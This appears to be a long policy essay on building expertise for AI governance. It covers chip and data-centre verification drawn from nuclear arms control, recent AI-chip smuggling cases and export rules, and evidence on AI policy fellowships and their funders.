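Few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while the American company Nvidia dominates their design. An inspectorate with access to these companies' sales records could start with a good list of where new chips went. Large AI data centres are also hard to hide. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants in the Washington roundtable put current investment in them at more than $400 billion, compared with less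 than $50 billion for the whole Manhattan Project. Daley points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require data centre owners to hand over usage logs.

Baker studied whether verification on this basis could work for an AI treaty. For each of the main objections that governments and companies would probably raise, such as cost and the exposure of secrets, he looked for a nuclear agreement that had overcome an equal or greater difficulty. For example, governments may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly all disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear weapons. He concluded that with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had managed.

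The preparations would take a lot of work. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check how someone has used a chip without revealing the data or model on it. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system in advance, with legal powers they could expand later. Baker considered only training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, and he assumed that developers could not evade the rules by using ordinary ones. He also thought governments would accept less expense and inconvenience for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security was a low priority.

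The limited system would be valuable for training people even if no treaty followed. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA checked research reactors before it checked all of a country's nuclear facilities, and American and Soviet inspectors practised on intermediate-range missiles before moving on to long-range ones. Those early systems gave inspectors experience at lower stakes.

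The 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers rejects the comparison between chips and uranium. It argues that nuclear non-proliferation works like an export cartel, which needs an input that only its members can supply. Compute is AI's closest equivalent, but smugglers get around chip controls, Chinese companies may learn to make comparable chips, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Companies also want to sell their models widely. If freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, governments will have less reason to stockpile controlled chips.

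These are good arguments against a permanent ban that relies on withholding chips, but they are weaker against inspection, because a government can count things it cannot withhold. Tax inspectors, for example, spend long careers checking sales of goods that anyone may buy. Efficient algorithms are a more serious problem for chip inspectors, since counting large data centres becomes less and less useful if developers can build dangerous models in small ones. So far the leading companies have kept buying more chips as their algorithms improved, so the most capable models are probably still in the largest data centres.

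### Smuggling and the export rule of November 2026

A recent American prosecution illustrates how an inspection of AI chips can fail. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names the accused as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed its business in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors say the group sent servers to China and filled the supposed buyer's warehouse in Southeast Asia with thousands of replicas (Fortune, 2026).

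In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that these were non-working dummies and that one auditor was staying with a buyer in the region. In December, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers on the eve of a US Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that he has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large.

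A trained inspector could probably have exposed the dummies by switching some of them on. If a share f of the servers is fake and she tests n of them at random, her chance of missing every fake is about (1 − f)ⁿ. If one in ten were fake, 29 tests would give her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and if all were fake, one test would be enough. Nuclear inspectors routinely learn this kind of sampling. They also use seals that are hard to counterfeit, whereas a hair dryer defeated the stickers. The equivalent for chips would be a secret key inside each one, which it could use to answer an inspector's electronic challenge and prove its identity.

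Better inspections of the warehouse would not have found the real servers, and in other schemes nobody offered inspectors a warehouse to visit. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases. Prosecutors in Florida say that Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, bought chips bound for China. In Houston, people at a warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with a nonexistent brand's. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the arrest of another company owner, in California. Investigators have to notice that an estate agent has no reason to buy AI chips, much as the IAEA's analysts noticed the purpose stated on Syria's shipping documents.

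In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, including a senior Nvidia manager whom they called the central figure (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)). EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China. Each server holds eight chips. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the 74 servers could reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 200 days, but would need more than five years to reach California's 10²⁶. With the same chips, 2,107 servers could reach California's threshold in ten weeks. The servers missing from the Super Micro warehouse may have been slower, but a loss on that scale would still be too large for an inspectorate to ignore.

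Chinese companies that can rent chips abroad do not have to smuggle them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such rentals, which took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who knowingly supplies advanced American chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

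Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies and the exporters meet reporting requirements. The same rule formally cancels a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government never enforced. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

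Because American companies are exempt, officials will have to look beyond a company's address to who owns or controls it. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation of US-based companies with Chinese owners, some of which leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

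This is starting to create a job market. Chip companies, cloud providers and their lawyers will need people who can trace ownership and check how customers use computing power, and the government will need people to check their answers. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia said on 30 November that it planned to add a compliance officer who would report to the chief executive and the board. But a compliance department teaches its staff to protect the company from penalties, so someone who moves from there to a policy institute would still have to learn how to judge whether the rules are good.

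### Two kinds of inspector

IAEA safeguards check for diversion of nuclear material inside a state, while arms control lets states check one another. Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI usually apply the safeguards model to computing inside a country. A training programme has to choose which model to teach first, because the skills they require only partly overlap.

| | Safeguards inside a state | Arms control between states |
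|---|---|---|
| Nuclear task | Detect the diversion of a significant quantity from a civilian site | Judge whether a rival's weapons or tests break an agreement |
| Possible AI task | Check that a data centre uses its chips as its owner declared | Check that neither the United States nor China secretly trains a model above an agreed size |
| Source of access | Rules that the host government applies to the site's owner | A protocol that the rivals negotiate |
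| Main skills | Inventory accounting, sampling, chip hardware, computer security, auditing | Treaty drafting, languages, intelligence analysis, military knowledge, protecting secrets during visits |

People trained in safeguards spend much of their time with plant operators and plant records. Arms control work varies by treaty. Some treaties relied on satellites alone, while under others each superpower sent 30 monitors to live beside a missile factory and check what left it. The monitors learned to recognise a banned missile by its size and to work without entering the factory.

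Arms control experts also have to advise their governments on how much an inspection reveals. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that access can reassure one side but also show it weaknesses in the other that it could later exploit. Daley thinks AI will make this problem harder. Better software would help an inspector find violations in a data centre's logs, but it would also help her infer secrets the agreement was not meant to expose. The owner would then want to disclose less, and politicians at home could use the remaining doubt to demand more access. An engineer trained only to build better detectors may not expect that improving one could make an agreement less likely.

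Daley works through an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and request visits if something looked wrong. Its staff would need the skills in both columns of the table. Few people have all of them, so nuclear teams combine people with different skills. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) brings together a safeguards researcher, a physicist who spent nearly three decades at American national laboratories, a former IAEA lawyer and a former Russian arms negotiator.

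People with safeguards skills will probably find work sooner. A government can inspect data centres on its own territory without waiting for Beijing or Washington to agree, and LaRoche and Panda consider domestic AI governance more urgent. Export enforcement differs from both kinds of nuclear verification because American officials check private buyers in other countries under American rules. It would give inspectors practice with chips and shipping records, but little experience with a rival government that has agreed to be inspected and tries to limit what they see.

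Arms control specialists have begun to apply their methods to AI. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days working with arms control datasets at a research sprint on AI governance. One of the resulting papers, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars et al., 2026), discusses how to measure the intensity of verification, since agreements differ in how many inspection mechanisms they have and how much access these give. A student can practise this kind of comparison on public treaties, without access to an AI company.

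### The people building tools for data centres

A small group of engineers and researchers is trying to invent instruments for AI verification. About 40 of them met for two days in Berkeley, California, at a workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, and mostly agreed on what to build first. The owner of a data centre would declare what its computers are doing, and the other side would check the declaration with devices that fit onto existing equipment. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, which matters because there is no accepted way to prove that a chip contains no hidden functions.

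One draft design shows how inspectors could check a data centre's declarations about a model that answers users' requests. An optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, copies the light signals that leave the building. The inspectors' computer turns each answer into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the answer but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors take only the hashes off site. Later they choose some answers at random, and a sealed computer inside the data centre repeats the calculation with the declared model and request. If the new answer's hash matches the original, the declaration was true for that answer.

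The sampling works as it does for dummy servers. If n random checks find no violation, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that violations make up less than about 3/n of the traffic, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 5 per cent when n is large. Three hundred clean checks lower the limit to about 1 per cent, and 10,000 lower it to about 0.03 per cent, regardless of the data centre's size.

A small share of a very large data centre can still be a lot of computing. If 1 per cent of the traffic represents 1 per cent of the work, then in a data centre with 100,000 chips like those in the Taiwanese case, that traffic represents the work of 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ operations in about four months. The design is less suited to training, because thousands of chips exchange results for weeks, and an inspector might need the whole data centre to repeat a section of the run. It also covers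 only declared data centres.

Building such a system takes an unusual mix of people. The group is looking for specialists in data-centre networks, programmable chips, optical components, cryptography and hardware security, as well as engineers who have built high-speed trading systems. It also wants arms control veterans, diplomats, people who know the Chinese AI industry, and founders who could turn a prototype into a product. Participants at the workshop described the field as tiny and held back by shortages of people and money. They were recruiting, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but the field probably is short of people, since its workshop fit into one room.

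The participants found that China has hardly any community working on AI verification for treaties. Engineers from both countries need to have tried to break a verification device if both governments are to trust it. Soviet and American scientists could test radiation detectors together in 1989 because each side had physicists who had studied the problem. Panda and McKeon have proposed an exchange between nuclear and AI verification experts, but such a programme in America would not by itself produce Chinese counterparts.

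Beginners can learn this work without a frontier company's permission, which is a big advantage for training. Engineers can build small but fairly realistic demonstrations from off-the-shelf parts, such as a device that copies the traffic on a network and a few computers to check it. A university could therefore teach verification engineering with a rack of ordinary servers and an open-weight model. Trying the tools in a full-sized data centre would still require the companies' cooperation.

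### Work that would outlast a ban

A ban on dangerous AI could rely on chips for decades only if chips stayed scarce and developers kept needing large numbers of them. Smuggling, Chinese manufacturing and better algorithms make that unlikely. A profession that monitors chips would need only employers who will pay, for ten or fifteen years, to know where large groups of chips are and what they are used for, and methods that remain useful when the chips change.

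Chips probably meet that lower standard. Export controls already create some of the demand. A government that fears a rival's AI will also want to track the rival's data centres even without a treaty, just as the United States wanted to detect Soviet underground nuclear tests that no treaty banned. Sampling, applying tamper-proof seals and tracing false buyers work the same way across chip generations, so an inspector who learned these skills on B300 servers could use them on the next generation, and on Chinese chips if China gave her access.

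Chip inspection would be a narrower profession than nuclear safeguards. An IAEA inspector who finds 8 kilograms of plutonium missing knows why it matters, but an AI inspector could not tell from 1,000 undeclared chips whether anyone had trained a dangerous model on them. She would have to work with people who test models, and a government adviser would need some knowledge of both jobs.

If the US Commerce Department and the companies it regulates employ nearly all the inspectors, most will spend their careers trying to stop Chinese companies from getting chips. Chinese officials would then have good reason not to trust them to inspect neutrally or to be partners in a joint experiment. A foundation could pay for some posts outside that system and let the people in them publish.

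It could also pay for a practice site at a university with a modest data centre. One team of trainees could hide servers, swap labels and falsify logs while another tried to catch them, and then the teams could switch roles. Testers already check DNA suppliers in a similar way, by placing disguised orders. Trainees would learn which kinds of cheating are easy, which the inspectors in the Super Micro case apparently did not know, and the university could repeat the exercise whenever the hardware changed.

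## Programme records: what fellowships and retraining have produced

AI field-builders have copied fellowships more than any other part of arms control and biosecurity training. A fellowship needs no treaty or inspectorate, and it usually doesn't need an AI company's consent. Several have run long enough to have alumni, but the people who run them collected most of the evidence about how those alumni fared.

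### Policy fellowships

The Horizon Fellowship sends people who understand AI, biotechnology or another new technology to work in Washington for up to two years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks as hosts. Horizon trains the fellows, introduces them to possible hosts and pays for the placement, according to an interview in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. A fellow can spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress. The 2026 class of 35 was Horizon's largest, and the programme now has more than 100 fellows and alumni.

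This design suits AI because fellows already have technical knowledge, so no company has to give them access. It does need offices that want the help. Horizon has found a placement for every fellow, but an office has little reason to refuse a skilled worker whom someone else pays for. The number of hosts that hire their fellow when Horizon's funding ends would be a better measure of demand.

GovAI, a research organisation with offices in London and Washington, trains people mainly by having them do research. Its seasonal fellows spend three months on a supervised project of their choice, attend seminars and meet people in the field. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 81 seasonal fellows in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, though the director's introduction gives 74. GovAI received 18,000 applications that year and accepted fewer than one in 200.

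GovAI also hosts visiting researchers for a year (15 in 2025) and lends some to Britain's technology ministry and the OECD. It has found that the field urgently needs people who are not researchers. In 2026 it planned a separate track in its London summer fellowship for people with experience in communications, operations, events or fundraising.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a three-month fellowship. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. They include a former US Army official who negotiated on weapons policy at the United Nations, a Marine Corps pilot, a British diplomat who trained in Cantonese, and a second-year undergraduate. At least five had already held another AI fellowship.

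None of the 28 fellows lists experience training models at a frontier AI company. The closest is a senior fellow who worked on human rights and platform rules at Facebook. The class has a lot of government experience, and several members have technical degrees, but it brings almost no tacit knowledge of the kind that retired weapons scientists took to universities.

### Where fellows work afterwards

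About 60 per cent of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. Fellows from 2025 have joined the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks such as the Institute for Law and AI, and companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI doesn't say how many went to each kind of employer. Among the 2024 IAPS fellows, one who had managed projects at Tesla and Apple took a job in responsible AI at Microsoft, and a software engineer accepted a position at GovAI.

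Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the broadest count, based on the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including GovAI and IAPS. Roughly 80 per cent were still working in AI safety, most of them for non-profits. About 4.5 per cent were at frontier AI companies but outside the safety teams.

Clay calls these results directional. He sorted people quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of a job in AI safety. He could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field has less reason to mention it. A third of the profiles come from MATS, a fellowship for technical researchers. His 80 per cent therefore doesn't contradict GovAI's 60 per cent, which covers one programme and counts only longer-term jobs in governance.

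A large share of fellows go on to work at non-profits, which makes placement rates harder for a funder to interpret. Charitable foundations pay for many of these non-profits, and sometimes the same foundation pays for both the fellowship and the later job. A high placement rate may then partly reflect how much foundations are spending. A job in a government department that pays its own staff is better evidence that someone outside the field wanted the training.

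Clay also found that 11 per cent of alumni went on to another fellowship, which he thought inefficient. One reader replied that some people need six months to change careers and others need three. That is plausible, but people may also take a second fellowship because they can't find a job, and Clay's data can't separate the two explanations.

### Teaching AI to nuclear specialists

GovAI and IAPS introduce people to AI policy, while the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) teaches AI to people who already make nuclear policy. *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) invites applications from people who typically have at least seven to ten years' experience in deterrence, arms control or a related field. Participants keep their jobs during the programme, which runs from March to December.

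Participants spend five days in the San Francisco Bay Area, where AI researchers demonstrate systems and show how they evaluate them. Monthly online seminars follow. Participants also work in small groups on practical problems such as early warning of an attack, crisis communications and verification. The institute, an American non-profit, weighs how close applicants are to real decisions.

The Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator chose 26 people from more than 100 applicants for its first cohort. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists 14 from US government departments or the armed forces, four from nuclear weapons laboratories and production sites, and two from a government-funded research centre. The other six work for NATO, the United Nations, two non-profits, a university and a philanthropic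 adviser. The one from a university is Rebecca Gibbons, who has criticised the Manhattan Project as a model for AI.

Carnegie Corporation of New York justified its grant by saying that most nuclear experts in civil society and academia lack the technical fluency to judge how AI will affect deterrence and arms control, but only three of the 26 participants work for a university or a non-profit that does nuclear policy. The institute's choice of officials makes sense if the aim is to influence decisions soon, because some of them brief generals and the head of NATO. But officials can rarely criticise their own government in public, so the programme has so far done less for independent expertise.

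Like biosecurity's part-time fellowship, the format builds on what participants already know. It is also cheap, as Carnegie's $400,000 covers 25 to 30 people a year for two years, or roughly $7,000 to $8,000 each. The first class finishes this month, so nobody knows yet whether its members give better advice. After the week in California, a member of the institute's staff wrote in *Two Black Boxes* that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need a shared understanding (Murphy, 2026).

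The nuclear field trains its own people in an older programme, a summer boot camp on nuclear policy that the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) has run in San Diego since 2003. IGCC (2026) reports that the 22nd class had 32 graduates. Both nuclear programmes are much easier to enter than the ones for AI governance.

| Programme | Format | Places | Applicants | Share accepted |
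|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI seasonal fellowship, 2025 | Three months, full time | 81 | 18,000 | 0.5% |
| Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity, 2026 | Ten months, part time | 25 | More than 270 | 9% |
| IGCC boot camp, 2026 | Nearly two weeks | 32 | Nearly 150 | About a fifth |
| AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, 2026 | Ten months, part time | 26 | More than 100 | About a quarter |

AI governance evidently has no trouble attracting applicants. Some of the 18,000 were probably not serious, since an online form takes little effort and a chatbot can help fill it in. By contrast, only a few thousand people in the world would qualify for a nuclear programme that asks for years of experience. Even so, AI governance does not have the shortage of young recruits that worried the Ford and MacArthur foundations, and is shorter of supervisors, places and jobs.

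The Accelerator has no members from AI companies, so it does little to teach AI developers about nuclear policy. In September, Panda and McKeon argued in an article that nuclear and AI specialists need to talk more, and proposed an "expert verification exchange". They admire the technical work on AI verification but expect people to struggle to turn a good instrument into a diplomatic agreement and then into a lasting institution. They also urge the field to assemble technical advisers. McKeon knows the Accelerator well because he was a programme officer at Carnegie when it made the grant.

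A photograph in the article shows American and Soviet flags together at the Nevada Test Site in 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory. Those visits needed the consent of two governments, but an exchange among specialists in one country could begin with only a funder and willing employers. For example, a former treaty inspector could spend a month with engineers who are building tools to check data centres, and one of those engineers could join a course for arms control negotiators, without either needing to see a company's secrets.

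### Biosecurity borrows from AI safety

AI field-builders have long looked to biosecurity for models, but in 2026 some people in biosecurity began to borrow from AI. In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, Abbey wrote on behalf of the team that funds training and recruitment at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. She credited much of the progress in AI safety and governance to field-building programmes, and said biosecurity was now probably neglected by comparison. AI could make dangerous pathogens easier to engineer, so she wanted more people working on protective equipment, cleaner buildings, early detection and rapid medical treatments.

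Biosecurity lagged mainly for newcomers, who lacked a way in like the courses, student groups and three-month fellowships that AI safety offers. Abbey could name only one organisation devoted entirely to building the biosecurity field. The same foundation also supports the much older Emerging Leaders fellowship at Johns Hopkins, but that programme takes people who already have relevant jobs. Organisers who replied to Abbey listed several university research programmes with biosecurity tracks, so the gap may have been somewhat smaller than she thought.

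Grace Braithwaite, a former doctor who co-founded the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, became its first full-time employee in November 2025, with money from Coefficient Giving. Braithwaite (2026) reports that the hub worked with ERA, which had run AI fellowships in Cambridge for about five years, to add a group working on AI and biology. Around half of that group now have jobs in biosecurity. The hub also helped SPAR, a part-time AI research programme, add a biosecurity stream.

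This is an encouraging start, but Braithwaite does not say how many fellows there were or how many already worked in biosecurity, and she was writing within about two months of the fellowship's end in March. At the hub's symposium that month, 92 per cent of those who gave feedback found the event valuable and 89 per cent made at least one useful connection. These figures help an organiser plan the next event, but they can't show whether anyone became an expert. Braithwaite attributes her own change of career to a small weekly working group that existed before the hub, so a field can also recruit people through friendships that programme records don't include.

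AI safety's growth is uncertain evidence for its methods, because its fellowships expanded in the same years that ChatGPT made AI famous and governments and companies began hiring people to work on AI risks. The effect of the fellowships is as hard to isolate as that of Sloan's biosecurity grants. If ChatGPT caused most of the growth, biosecurity organisers who copy the fellowships will get less from them than they hope.

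The differences between the fields also matter when biosecurity borrows from AI. A newcomer to AI can finish a useful project in three months with a laptop and an open-weight model, but someone who wants to improve a respirator or test a way of sterilising air needs a workshop or laboratory, and probably more time. Abbey allows for this by recommending biosecurity programmes for places with many biologists and physical engineers. She also warns that projects such as looking for weaknesses in defences could produce dangerous information, so supervisors would have to check topics more carefully. Research on how AI affects biological risk is closer to what the AI fellowships already do, and the borrowing started there.

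Another limit, pointed out in a reply to Abbey, is that most biosecurity institutions are in a few rich countries and researchers elsewhere have little to practise on. Its writer suggested cheap projects, such as sampling the air in schools or pooling nasal swabs from clinics, that would both detect outbreaks and train local scientists.

### MacArthur's exit from the nuclear field

After a fellowship brings people into a field, somebody has to employ them. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports that private donors gave about $47 million a year for work on nuclear issues, of which the MacArthur Foundation provided about $15 million. In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after making final grants of about $30 million over three years.

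Toma, who had long worked with foundations in this area, expected total funding to fall by only about $5 million a year, because the philanthropic adviser Longview planned to give $10 million. She nevertheless predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". That looks too strong for an 11 per cent cut, but the cut would affect some organisations more than others because they had few other large donors. MacArthur's grants also ran for several years and let grantees decide how to spend the money, unlike small restricted grants. Toma was trying to persuade new funders to enter the field, so she also had a reason to describe the danger vividly.

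Two years later the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) examined the final grants. Evaluators held 62 interviews over 20 months, about half with grantees and half with other experts and funders. They also read grant reports and counted publications and events. Then they rated each group of grants on a four-point scale of no, some, mixed or good progress.

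| Purpose of the grants | Amount | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people into the field | $5.5 million | Mixed progress | Stories of alumni who spoke, published or found jobs; 63 workplace policies on diversity and inclusion |
| Challenge established thinking about deterrence | $4.3 million | Some progress | New networks and conversations; research still under way |
| Reduce the risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | Some progress | Grantees understood other groups' concerns better, but nuclear energy and nuclear security groups still distrusted each other |
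| Support the field's main organisations | $12.8 million | Good progress | All tried to raise money; nearly half found some replacement funding |

The evidence is mostly about activity. The evaluators counted 63 policies, 33 of which began during the final grants, but a policy on fair hiring does not show whether the people hired became good analysts. After the highest-rated grants, more than half of the organisations had still not found replacement funding. The evaluators also noted that two years is a short time to produce rigorous research.

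The evaluation's most useful finding for field-builders came from a few grantees, who saw that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluation also found that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves. A donor can spend years recruiting new people and lose them first when it withdraws, because the established experts have the secure posts.

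The nuclear field survived MacArthur's departure. When evaluators asked the main organisations about the future, most were anxious but hopeful, a couple felt that they or the field were in crisis, and a couple were confident. The evaluation has no count of people who left, so it cannot confirm Toma's prediction of a brain drain. MacArthur ended the programme earlier than it had planned, and its staff concluded that a funder should make a concrete exit plan at the start. An endowment like the one MacArthur gave Stanford in 2021 is one such plan, though it pays for only one fellow at a time.

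### Who pays for AI governance

GovAI's spending almost doubled in 2025 to $11.9 million, about 60 per cent of it on staff and fellows. It names three large funders for that year: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview, which also advises donors on nuclear weapons. It also received smaller gifts through two donation websites. GovAI does not say how much each funder gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether it depends on one funder as heavily as some nuclear groups depended on the MacArthur Foundation.

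AI governance and biosecurity training share a funder. Coefficient Giving supports GovAI, the Cambridge hub and the Johns Hopkins fellowship. When a member of its staff wrote informally that biosecurity needed more attention, she invited existing AI programmes to add biosecurity tracks and apply for grants. That may well be good advice, and Coefficient Giving wasn't proposing to cut AI governance. But a change of mind at one foundation can affect who gets trained in both fields, and a bad year for its donors could hurt both.

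AI governance may be more exposed to the loss of a major funder than the nuclear field was. Twenty of the Accelerator's 26 members have jobs that the US government pays for directly or indirectly, and those jobs did not disappear when MacArthur left. If Clay is right that most alumni of AI fellowships work for non-profits, fewer of them have that protection. But AI companies and governments are still hiring, so a good researcher who lost a grant could probably find other work more easily than a specialist in missile treaties. The field would keep her skills, but she might be less independent, because a frontier company would be one of her most likely employers.

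The funders' own investments are a further complication. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, while the investor Jaan Tallinn provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. An AI governance researcher can therefore take no money from AI companies and still have a funder with a stake in one, though this does not show that a grant influenced anyone's conclusions. Today's organisations could publish ties of this sort, which Wilson had to find in archives.

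Funders could first add up who gives how much to whom in AI governance, as in Toma's data on nuclear policy. They could then identify organisations that would close if one donor left, and offer them a reserve or a second funder while money is plentiful.

### A study that could tell

No fellowship in AI governance has shown how much difference it makes. GovAI accepts fewer than one in 200 applicants, and people that good might have found jobs in the field anyway. Some were already working in it. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) mentions that some fellows used their three months to extend earlier work. Alumni surveys don't settle the question either. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a survey of 123 people from the technical fellowship and cautions that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and that their view of what MATS did for them is subjective.

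Getting a job is also a weak measure of expertise. It shows that an employer liked the fellow, but not that she can tell a good safety report from a bad one. A year is too short to show whether she would stay in the field if funding fell.

The large number of applicants makes a better study possible. Selectors can reject most of the 18,000 with some confidence, but they can't reliably rank the last few hundred. GovAI could admit the clear favourites, enter the finalists it can't rank into a lottery for the remaining places, and follow the lottery's winners and losers for five years. Any differences between the two groups at the start would then be due to chance.

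The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If a share p₁ of the winners and p₂ of the losers end up in long-term AI governance jobs, then for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 60 per cent of lottery winners and 40 per cent of losers get such jobs, a study needs about 94 people in each group to detect the difference. If 50 per cent of losers get them, it needs about 384 in each group. GovAI expected to host around 100 seasonal fellows in 2026. If it filled half that many places by lottery each year, it would need two years to detect the larger effect and nearly eight to detect the smaller one. Several fellowships could get an answer sooner by running the same lottery and combining their results.

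The researchers should also test what people learned. A year after the fellowship, they could ask both groups to read a company's safety report with errors added and write a page of advice for a minister. Graders would mark the advice without knowing who had won a place. Each year the researchers would record who pays each person's salary, to show how many jobs depend on the fellowship's own funders.

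Some applicants who are not selected will enter other fellowships, so a study of this kind measures what one programme adds when others are available. A foundation needs that estimate when deciding whether to renew a grant, but it would understate the value of having fellowships at all.

A small programme such as the Accelerator could use a simpler version. Its grant pays for two classes, so in a future round the institute could choose both at once and draw lots to decide which goes first. Everyone chosen would get a place, and those waiting would serve as the comparison group for a year. With 26 people in each class, the test could reliably detect only a large improvement, enough to move a typical official from the middle of the untrained group to about its 78th percentile.
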